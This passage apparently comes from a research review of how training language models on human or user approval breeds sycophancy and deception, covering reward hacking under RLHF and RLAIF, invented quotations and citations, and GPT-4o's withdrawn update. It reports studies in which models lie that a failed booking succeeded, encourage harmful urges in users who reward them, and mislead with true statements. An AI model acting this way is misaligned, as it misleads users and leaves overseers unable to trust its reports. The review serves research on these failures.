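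They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. The endorsing replies also made them surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Making the style warmer or more neutral made no difference to either of these last two effects.

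Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, with no neutral condition, because they found that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval. People may therefore have been rewarding the endorsement or punishing the criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o: one agreed with the user, one questioned the user's views, and one set out several perspectives without taking sides. To make the third version neutral enough, they had to add a second step that removed leftover affirmation from its replies. After a short conversation with each version, 54.6% of 500 people chose the agreeing one as the one they would most like to keep talking to, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it had understood them best,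 but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. In the study, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

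The question a developer asks raters therefore matters. Participants in this experiment would have favoured the validating chatbot if asked which they enjoyed more, and the challenging one if asked which had taught them more. A developer can tell paid annotators to judge by the second standard but cannot control how users judge when they click a thumbs up, and OpenAI had to withdraw an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025. Participants in the *Science* experiments often called the endorsing models "objective", "fair" or "honest", so even a rater told to reward objectivity could reward agreement.

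All three experiments dealt with personal problems, which rarely have a known correct answer. They show that people prefer agreement to its alternatives, and in the *Science* experiments the endorsement went against what most outsiders thought. None of the three shows how often raters would accept a false statement of fact because it suited them.

### Length and detail

Raters may prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful information or because it looks more thorough. Researchers use the term "length bias" for a preference for length itself. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with answer length until repetition became a problem. They did not vary length while holding content fixed, so their result cannot separate the two reasons.

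In the misconception test, Sharma and colleagues also tried corrections that told the user they were wrong without explaining why. The reward model scored the convincing falsehood higher than these bare corrections 95% of the time, but when the correction included an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher.

The reward model scored a detailed wrong answer above a brief correct one. Rewarding explanations is reasonable because they give the reader something to test, but the false answers included explanations too. The test was severe, since the false replies were the best of 4,096 and the bare corrections were not selected this way. But optimisation also searches for high-scoring answers, so a policy in training may find similar false ones.

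Hosking and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT's answers to coding questions with human answers. Readers preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

A preference for length could favour verifying answers, because sources and checks take up space, and this could partly offset the penalty for hedging. But it would favour padding just as much. Crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment do not seem to have treated length as proof of accuracy, since they marked more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest answers than in those between.

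### One side or several

Under the second premise, raters also prefer an answer that keeps to a single line of argument. The choice among three versions of GPT-4o does not clearly support this. Most people preferred the agreeing version to the neutral one, which set out several perspectives, but the agreeing version differed both in taking a side and in taking the user's side. The version that questioned the user also argued in one direction, and it got far less support.

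PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on a series of studies in which people discussed political issues with chatbots. In the first, 1,083 American participants talked about gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, the researchers separated an agreeing chatbot's one-sided presentation of facts from its validation of the person. They found that the one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

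If that result carries over to raters, one-sidedness persuades people without earning much approval, so training on approval would do little to select for it directly. Training could still favour it indirectly by rewarding answers that agree with the rater. PsyPost also reports that people saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased, so raters who want balance might choose a one-sided answer because it agrees with them and doesn't look one-sided to them.

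People can also like chatbots that present opposing views. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, describes two studies, with 177 and 58 participants, of a chatbot that offered four mainstream articles on climate change and four that opposed climate action or called the problem a hoax. Participants generally responded well whether or not they believed in conspiracy theories, and the believers trusted the chatbot more. The studies had no one-sided chatbot for comparison.

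They do show that a balanced answer can be inaccurate. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warned that setting fringe views beside a scientific consensus can create a false equivalence. The correct answer to a settled question is largely one-sided, so a rater who rewards even-handedness would be rewarding a mistake.

None of these experiments tested the premise directly by having raters compare a one-sided answer with a balanced one of equal accuracy and length, on a question where they had not already given their own view. For now, the evidence for a preference for agreement is much stronger than the evidence for a preference for one-sided answers.

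### Correctness, expertise and time

Raters also reward correctness, since they usually prefer explained corrections, and optimising for their preferences can make answers more correct. When Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of its answers, the selected answers were more truthful than the model's usual ones. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic even with 4,096 to choose from, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

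How much a fault lowers an answer's rating seems to depend on how easily people can see it. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 answers while another group rated the answers' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Workers also agreed with one another far more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which take more effort to check.

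The crowdworkers had little time for that effort. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer, which left at most twelve seconds per judgement, including reading time.

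This complicates the comparison with the researchers, who found far more errors. They had more expertise, but they also checked carefully and had a reason to care about the result, and the experiment didn't separate these factors. The researchers suggest using trained annotators with incentives to be accurate. If time was the main constraint, paying people to spend half an hour on each pair would also help.

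Raters also improve when they learn which answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues turned their trivia task into a 50-question game with feedback after every round. Players won a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI expressed certainty only when it was correct, players relied on 94% of its confident answers in the early rounds and 99% later. Their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%.

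Other players used an AI that gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, and they relied on those answers 73% of the time. The AI's expressions of certainty were reliable for the remaining 30 questions, but these players still made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% among players whose AI had started out by hedging on correct answers. Even with immediate feedback, people took longer to recover from false confidence than from false doubt. Raters who never learn which answers were correct cannot make this adjustment.

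Without such feedback, people do not seem to lose their preference for agreement as they gain experience. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal decisions with one of the three versions of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm. Users of the agreeing version found the conversations more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood by it.

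## Whether optimising for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

A bias in what raters prefer does little damage until someone trains a model on it. In a study published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, using tasks where the researchers knew which answers were correct. People accepted many more of the wrong answers after the training. A re-analysis published at ICLR in 2026 found serious faults in how the model was trained.

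### The experiment

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, it had to write a Python program to solve a given problem.

Wen and colleagues started from two small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They first trained each to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning. For reading, they ran the reinforcement learning twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgements from an earlier debate experiment on the same kind of question, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, they used the two-test reward.

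The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task, gave them practice questions, and kept the 35 who did not simply agree with whatever the model argued. For programming they hired 20 students and kept 10. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in the three minutes allowed, so the evaluators had to search it for the relevant part.

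| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. Each rate in that row is based on about 100 questions.

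With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging whether answers were correct. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points, but overall approval rose by only 6 points. If about half the answers were wrong, evaluators must also have accepted fewer of the correct ones. Training had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is worse than making every answer slightly more appealing.

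The error rate rose for most individual evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Arena reward and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

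In the most useful check, reported in an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on actual correctness. Correctness went up, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The control is imperfect for the reading task because the reward did nothing to improve the model's explanations. These were often so weak that evaluators answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

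### How the wrong answers persuaded

In the reading task, both the starting model and the trained one invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The starting model defended the wrong option with general remarks about subscriptions. The trained model defended the same option with what looked like quotations, with named economists and gains of billions of dollars a year, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. Evaluators had to give reasons for their verdicts, and one agreed with the trained model because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

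Real quotations could mislead as well. In one science-fiction story, robots called Belphins rule Earth. The trained model argued that the Belphins were an alien race and quoted lines that seemed to support this. An evaluator who looked up the quotations would have found some of them in the story, so checking them was not enough to expose the error.

The starting model sometimes began by defending answer A and finished by defending B, so evaluators could tell that something was wrong. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. This fits the suggestion that approval selects for a single line of argument, though consistency is a virtue in a correct answer too. The reading task also required the model to choose an answer and argue for it, so a reply such as "the passage doesn't settle this" would have failed. The experiment therefore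 can't show whether training removes expressions of doubt.

Wrong programs became convincing in a different way, by passing the few tests that evaluators tried. The starting model's faulty programs usually failed the first test, whereas the trained model's often passed all three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, yet only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's own tests.

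The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled nesting, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on tests, which these programs were good at passing. Evaluators tended to look first for familiar slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those. This is an improvement, but training removed the errors that people know how to find and left the others in place, much like the subtle error in the worked example that raters caught only 10% of the time.

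### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment. They ran the original code for the reading task with the Arena reward and reproduced the original training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they found that each policy they trained gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original researchers released chose B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that nearly always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, whatever else it learns.

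The cause was in the code, which cut every story down to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones and found that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored only the question, the two options and the argument, without seeing the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The chance of catching a factual error was therefore close to zero, far below the 29% that the correct answer needed to win in the worked example.

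A policy in this position has few ways to raise its reward other than producing more persuasive arguments. It has rarely had access to the evidence, its judge has never had access, and the format leaves no room for an answer that the evidence is missing. These conditions make the invented quotations seem less surprising.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions none of this, which is slightly too harsh. A table of training data in the appendix of Wen and colleagues lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options and the answer with its argument, so a careful reader could have worked out that the reward model did not see the passage. But the table does not show that the policy saw a shortened story, and the main text describes the whole arrangement as a standard RLHF pipeline.

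The re-analysis then corrected the set-up in two ways. It gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that could take in longer texts. It also made the policy reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and explained afterwards. With these changes, optimising the policy against a reward model fitted to ordinary people's preferences raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original policy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training curves in the appendix of the re-analysis run from 36% to 70%, so the size of the gain depends on which figures one uses.

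### The ablation, and what it leaves open

Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran a further test. They kept the new model and prompts but restored the main faults by shortening the policy's stories and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

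This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original. If it were, restoring the faults should have brought the hacking back, but it did not. Something else in the new set-up had already removed it, and they did not test whether that was the model or the prompts. One possible cause is a checker, described in the prompts, that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified before the judge reads the argument. If the checker was also running in the ablation, a reward model without the story could still have penalised invented quotations. In that case, a new safeguard would have prevented the hacking, rather than a bug fix.

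The two teams also measured different things. Chandna and colleagues looked for falling accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues reported more approval at unchanged accuracy. A policy whose accuracy stayed at 50% could still become more convincing. Only people can show whether it did, and the re-analysis included no human evaluators. It also covered only one of the three settings. Each training run took eight large processors about three days, which the researchers give as part of the reason for not doing more.

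For programming, the researchers checked the inputs but did not retrain any models. Between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's length limit and were cut off, and programs could be at most 384 tokens long. The tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which would account for some of the unreadability. It is less likely to explain why programs pass simple tests and fail hard ones, since the reward was for passing simple tests.

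The original researchers replied that they had restricted the reward model deliberately. They argued that evaluators with limited time can't check every answer against a long source, so a judge without the source is a fair stand-in for them. Chandna and colleagues report that the original study's first author also pointed to the earlier debate experiment, in which the human judges did not have the full text of the story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real.

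This is a reasonable defence of the raters' half of the set-up, since raters often do judge answers about documents they haven't read. But limits on raters' time don't explain why the *policy* should see only a tenth of the story. A model in ordinary use has normally received the document it is answering questions about, so it can answer correctly, and the re-analysis shows that it will when the reward favours correct answers. Answering from a shortened story is closer to a chatbot answering a question beyond its knowledge. That situation is common, but a developer would want the model to admit that it doesn't know, and this experiment gave it no way to do so.

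The human measurements still hold, since the re-analysis does not contradict the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training. They show that a policy can learn to fool people by optimising a reward based on less information than they have. Wen and colleagues never trained the policy on their evaluators' verdicts, and the evaluators had the passage, yet the policy's tricks still worked on them. The programming result is also still fairly good evidence that rewarding programs for passing light checks produces programs that pass them. But the experiment can no longer support an estimate of how large the effect is in RLHF as developers normally practise it.

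### When the judge sees everything and is still fooled

A judge may lack ability rather than information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set up this case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a fixed language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge read each problem and the policy's full solution, then decided whether the final answer was correct. The policy was a stronger model that started slightly below the judge's level of about 66% on these problems but soon overtook it. The researchers had the true answers but used them only for measurement.

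In their baseline, which trained the policy on this judge's verdicts alone, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also predicted correctness less well as training continued, because the policy was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A policy trained on the true answers peaked at about 77%. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the policy learned to exploit it sooner.

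In the DeepMind experiment, no story was missing and the problems weren't deliberately truncated as a trap. The policy could do the mathematics and was initially rewarded for doing so. The decline came only with prolonged training, as in the earlier experiments where a score rose steadily while true quality rose and then fell. Chandna and colleagues may have stopped training before any such decline, or their reward model may have been harder to exploit. However, the evaluator in the DeepMind experiment was a machine, so the results don't establish that people would have accepted the same solutions.

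### Admitting ignorance

The reading task forced the model to choose a side, but *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the model could say it didn't know. An AI assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of product details. The researchers edited the table so that the feature was listed as present, listed as absent, or not recorded for the cheapest item. Across 3,600 scenarios, they compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the assistant's claims were as follows.

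| What the assistant's table contained | Claimed the feature, before → after | Said it didn't know, before → after | Denied the feature, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Nothing recorded | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row is the clearest evidence so far for the fifth premise, that admitting doubt lowers approval and hidden errors don't. Before training, the assistant usually admitted it didn't know when it had no information, but afterwards it hardly ever did. Since the three situations were equally common, one can also calculate how often the assistant's table supported its claim that the product had the feature. The figure fell from 73% before training to 39% after, and it would have been 33% for an assistant that always said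 yes.

The model had not become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its internal belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gave to each option. They then defined a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and explicit claim|

An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, either directly, as with an honest speaker, or in reverse, as with a consistent liar. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs, which is Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model still tracked the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. A single multiple-choice probability is a rough measure of belief, but the change in the index is large.

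Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the replies after training receiving the top rating. Liang and colleagues also found more of what they call paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping task and became almost twice as damaging to the choices people made afterwards. It is hard to train away by fact-checking because each statement is true.

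These numbers come from a setting that makes the problem likely, since customers can't inspect the product and give their rating before they can find out whether it disappoints them. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the same models' misleading rhetoric increased by only about 8–10%, and on political questions by about 4–10%. A language model did the labelling. Human labellers barely agreed with one another on what counted as paltering or empty rhetoric, so the smaller increases are somewhat uncertain, whereas the claims about product features are easier to classify.

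### Invented sources

Citations offer a similar test, because they look like verification and readers seldom check them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% for post-trained models.

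Asking for citations made the difference much larger. The request raised fabrication in post-trained models and slightly lowered it in the three original pretrained ones, a gap of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also fitted a small preference model to surface features of the citations, without data on whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

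Nevertheless, Naboulsi's answer to whether reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". He predicted before collecting data that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting, but it did not. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the main result equally well, because a post-trained model asked for five references tends to supply five, whereas a pretrained model may not follow the request at all. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changed with it.

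### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval has misled people in practice, but object that this happened with feedback from users, which they regard as importantly different from feedback from paid annotators. The best-documented case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

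OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an updated model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

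The covariance result behind the fourth premise shows how a modest addition can do this, since a feature's covariances with separate reward signals add up. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose agreement with the user has a covariance of −0.02 with the main signal and +0.05 with thumbs-up data. Training then reduces agreement if the thumbs-up data has a weight below 0.4 and increases it if the weight is higher. Developers could therefore increase agreement without intending to.

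Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had already been part of the reward in training, so using it again to judge the result was likely to miss any faults that the reward had encouraged. Wen and colleagues had warned that developers who judge progress by human ratings can mistake a more convincing model for a better one.

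The post-mortem is only suggestive evidence about causes, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI published no test that removed one change at a time. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Neither account includes a count of factual errors. The episode shows that approval can reward agreement on a very large scale, but not how many false claims people accepted as a result.

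### Why users are easier to exploit than annotators

When an annotator compares two answers, the model usually knows nothing about that person. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a great deal in the course of a conversation, and the same user then clicks the button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with that knowledge. (Micah Carroll, who helped lead this work, is also one of the critics of the reading experiment.)

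Suppose 2% of users reward a harmful reply with +1, everyone else gives it −1, and a safe reply always earns 0. If the policy can't tell users apart, the harmful reply earns an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training suppresses it. If the conversation reveals which users are in the 2%, the harmful reply earns +1 with them. Optimisation adjusts the policy for each prompt separately, so it encourages the harmful reply for those users and suppresses it for the rest. The rarity of these users doesn't change the best policy, but it does limit how much data there is to learn it from.

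Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to give harmful encouragement to users who reward it, even when they make up only 2% of users. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rewarded good advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to act on the urges. The trained model identified these few from hints in their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers got the same result without telling the model outright that these users were gullible. An auditor who sampled a hundred conversations would have seen about two with such users.

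Another setting resembles the hidden installation failure in the theory of partial observation. A chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to question whether the trip was a good idea given the weather.

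Two remedies did less than the researchers expected. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but hardly changed its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the outright lies, but because training still rewarded approval, the model began talking users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

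Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they acknowledge that the simulations were unrealistic in some settings. Their therapy setting assumes only that a small minority of users reward bad advice, which is easy to believe. The distinction they draw between user and annotator feedback also has an exception. Some annotators, including Anthropic's for an early dataset, rate conversations they have held with the model themselves, so they reveal information about themselves much as users do.

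Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the training data prefers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compared pairs of models with the same pretraining, reports that preference training with DPO made one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, 3.6 times as sycophantic. But DPO on examples chosen to discourage sycophancy cut Mistral's rate from 28% to 2%. Sycophancy also fell roughly tenfold when Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to produce Llama 3.3.

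## Conceding a point and changing an answer

Suppose a model claims that a new tram line will reduce traffic, and a user objects that few people have ridden it so far. The model replies, "That's a fair point." It may then lower its estimate because low ridership is evidence against the claim. It may drop the claim because the user sounds annoyed. Or it may grant that ridership is low, add that new lines usually take a few years to attract riders, and still defend its conclusion.

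A model is updating if it lowers its estimate, and caving if it drops the claim to placate the user. If it grants the ridership figure but keeps its conclusion, it is making a rhetorical move, though the argument can also be sound. All these replies open with the same words, so how often a model concedes a point is a poor measure of its honesty.

### Concessions that persuade

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments and one-sided if it leaves them out. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports a 17-message experiment that checked an earlier meta-analysis by Jackson and Allen. Messages that raised an objection and rebutted it were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that raised an objection without answering it.

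The differences are small, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading people was practically zero (−0.002). This average combines two-sided messages that rebut objections with those that leave them unanswered. The latter were less persuasive than one-sided messages, but the correlation was weaker than 0.05. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.

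These studies measured persuasion, not ratings, but they suggest refining the argument that approval selects for one-sided answers. A model rewarded for persuading people would have little reason to avoid objections it can rebut, but it would have a reason to leave out the ones it can't, which are the ones an honest answer most needs to include.

Conceding a point may help to win an argument. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia analysed 3,051 debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the strategies in each reply. Conceding or compromising was the strongest predictor of success, with a regression coefficient of 0.86, where 0 would mean no association. Empathy was second at 0.39, and the category for logical reasoning and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient of −0.16.

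In one of these debates, someone argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. The writer of the successful reply agreed up to a point, without giving up anything, then argued that extra money matters less once a person is comfortable. Freeborn and colleagues think concessions work by bringing people's background assumptions closer together, so they weigh later evidence in the same way. They accept that politeness, length or topic could also explain the pattern, and people checked only some of the labels. Still, a model trained to persuade could plausibly learn to concede more often without becoming more likely to revise its conclusions.

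### A standard for good updating

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how strong the objection is as evidence. Bayes' rule measures this by comparing how often the objection would come up if the answer were wrong and if it were right:

odds of being wrong afterwards = odds of being wrong before × P(objection | wrong) / P(objection | right)

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, so the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 4. If users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. An objection therefore raises the odds that the answer is wrong to 3 to 4, and the model should now be about 57% sure. It should admit more doubt and ideally check its answer, but it should keep that answer.

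If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection would not be evidence either way, and a model that was 80% sure of its answer should stay 80% sure. But suppose the user produces a document that would turn up in 50% of cases where the answer is wrong and 1% of cases where it is right. The odds that the answer is wrong rise to 50 to 4, so the model should now be only 7% sure of it and should switch. Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence, because people who object once tend to insist whether or not they are right.

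Who is objecting matters only as far as it affects these rates. A professor's objection deserves more weight in her own field because she is less likely to object to a correct answer there, but her annoyance deserves no weight.

A model that updates well also can't predict the direction of its own revisions. In the example, users object 14% of the time, which lowers the model's confidence to 57%. The other 86% say nothing, which should raise its confidence to 84%, because silence is weak evidence that the answer is right. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is 80%, the model's starting confidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A model violates it if it reliably becomes more confident as it argues or reliably gives way.

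Counting changed answers misses much of an objection's effect. The model in the example starts with a lead of 1.39 for its own answer on a logarithmic scale, and the objection removes 1.10, so its confidence drops a lot but its answer stays the same. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure the lead and the loss separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They point out that one model may change its answers less often than another simply because it was surer to begin with.

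### What models do when users object

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models weigh the same argument differently when it comes from a user. They collected answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models, then showed each model a different answer from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the rival answer was right. The model sometimes judged the two answers side by side and sometimes received the rival answer in a follow-up message. The table shows averages over the eight models.

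| How the rival answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 31% | 56% |
| Formal follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Formal follow-up with only the letter | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, switched to the rival answer more often when a follow-up presented it with full reasoning than when they compared the two answers directly. The models changed 16% of their correct answers when the formal follow-up gave only an answer letter, but 45% when it included a detailed argument for a wrong answer.

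The models did respond to argument quality. A separate model scored a sample of the arguments out of 25, and successful rebuttals scored on average 0.89 points higher than the reasoning they replaced. Where rebuttals failed, the original reasoning scored 2.58 points higher. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) also found that content matters. Giving five models arguments for only one side of 30 contested questions moved their answers towards that side, and the effect was weaker when the arguments were about a different question. This doesn't rule out sycophancy, because relevant arguments also show what the user wants to hear. A model that updated well would also take into account that someone had picked the arguments to support one side.

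Wording had a larger effect than reasoning in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. The formal letter-only message and "The answer should be C" contain the same information, yet models abandoned 16% of right answers after the formal message and 76% after the casual one. They may have treated the casual message as an instruction or a correction from an answer key, which would make changing the answer more reasonable. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 97.5% of its right answers after the casual message, though it had done much better than its predecessor on a different test of sycophancy. A low rate on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

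In every row of the table, models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Since they had got about half of these questions wrong, objections made them more accurate. But a model that starts out 90% correct has many more right answers to lose. At the rates for full reasoning, it would lose 41 percentage points and gain 7, ending at about 56%. At those rates, objections would improve accuracy only if it started below about 60%. These estimates assume that models give way equally often on easier questions, which they may not.

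Objections that don't suggest an alternative help even less. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the result depends on how much a model is allowed to write before answering again. With enough room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to correct itself.

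Some measures hide this distinction. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the SycEval benchmark for counting every change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophancy, including corrections after a valid challenge. A model can also abandon its answer without adopting the user's. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that treating abandoning an answer and adopting the user's as the same can reverse the result of a comparison.

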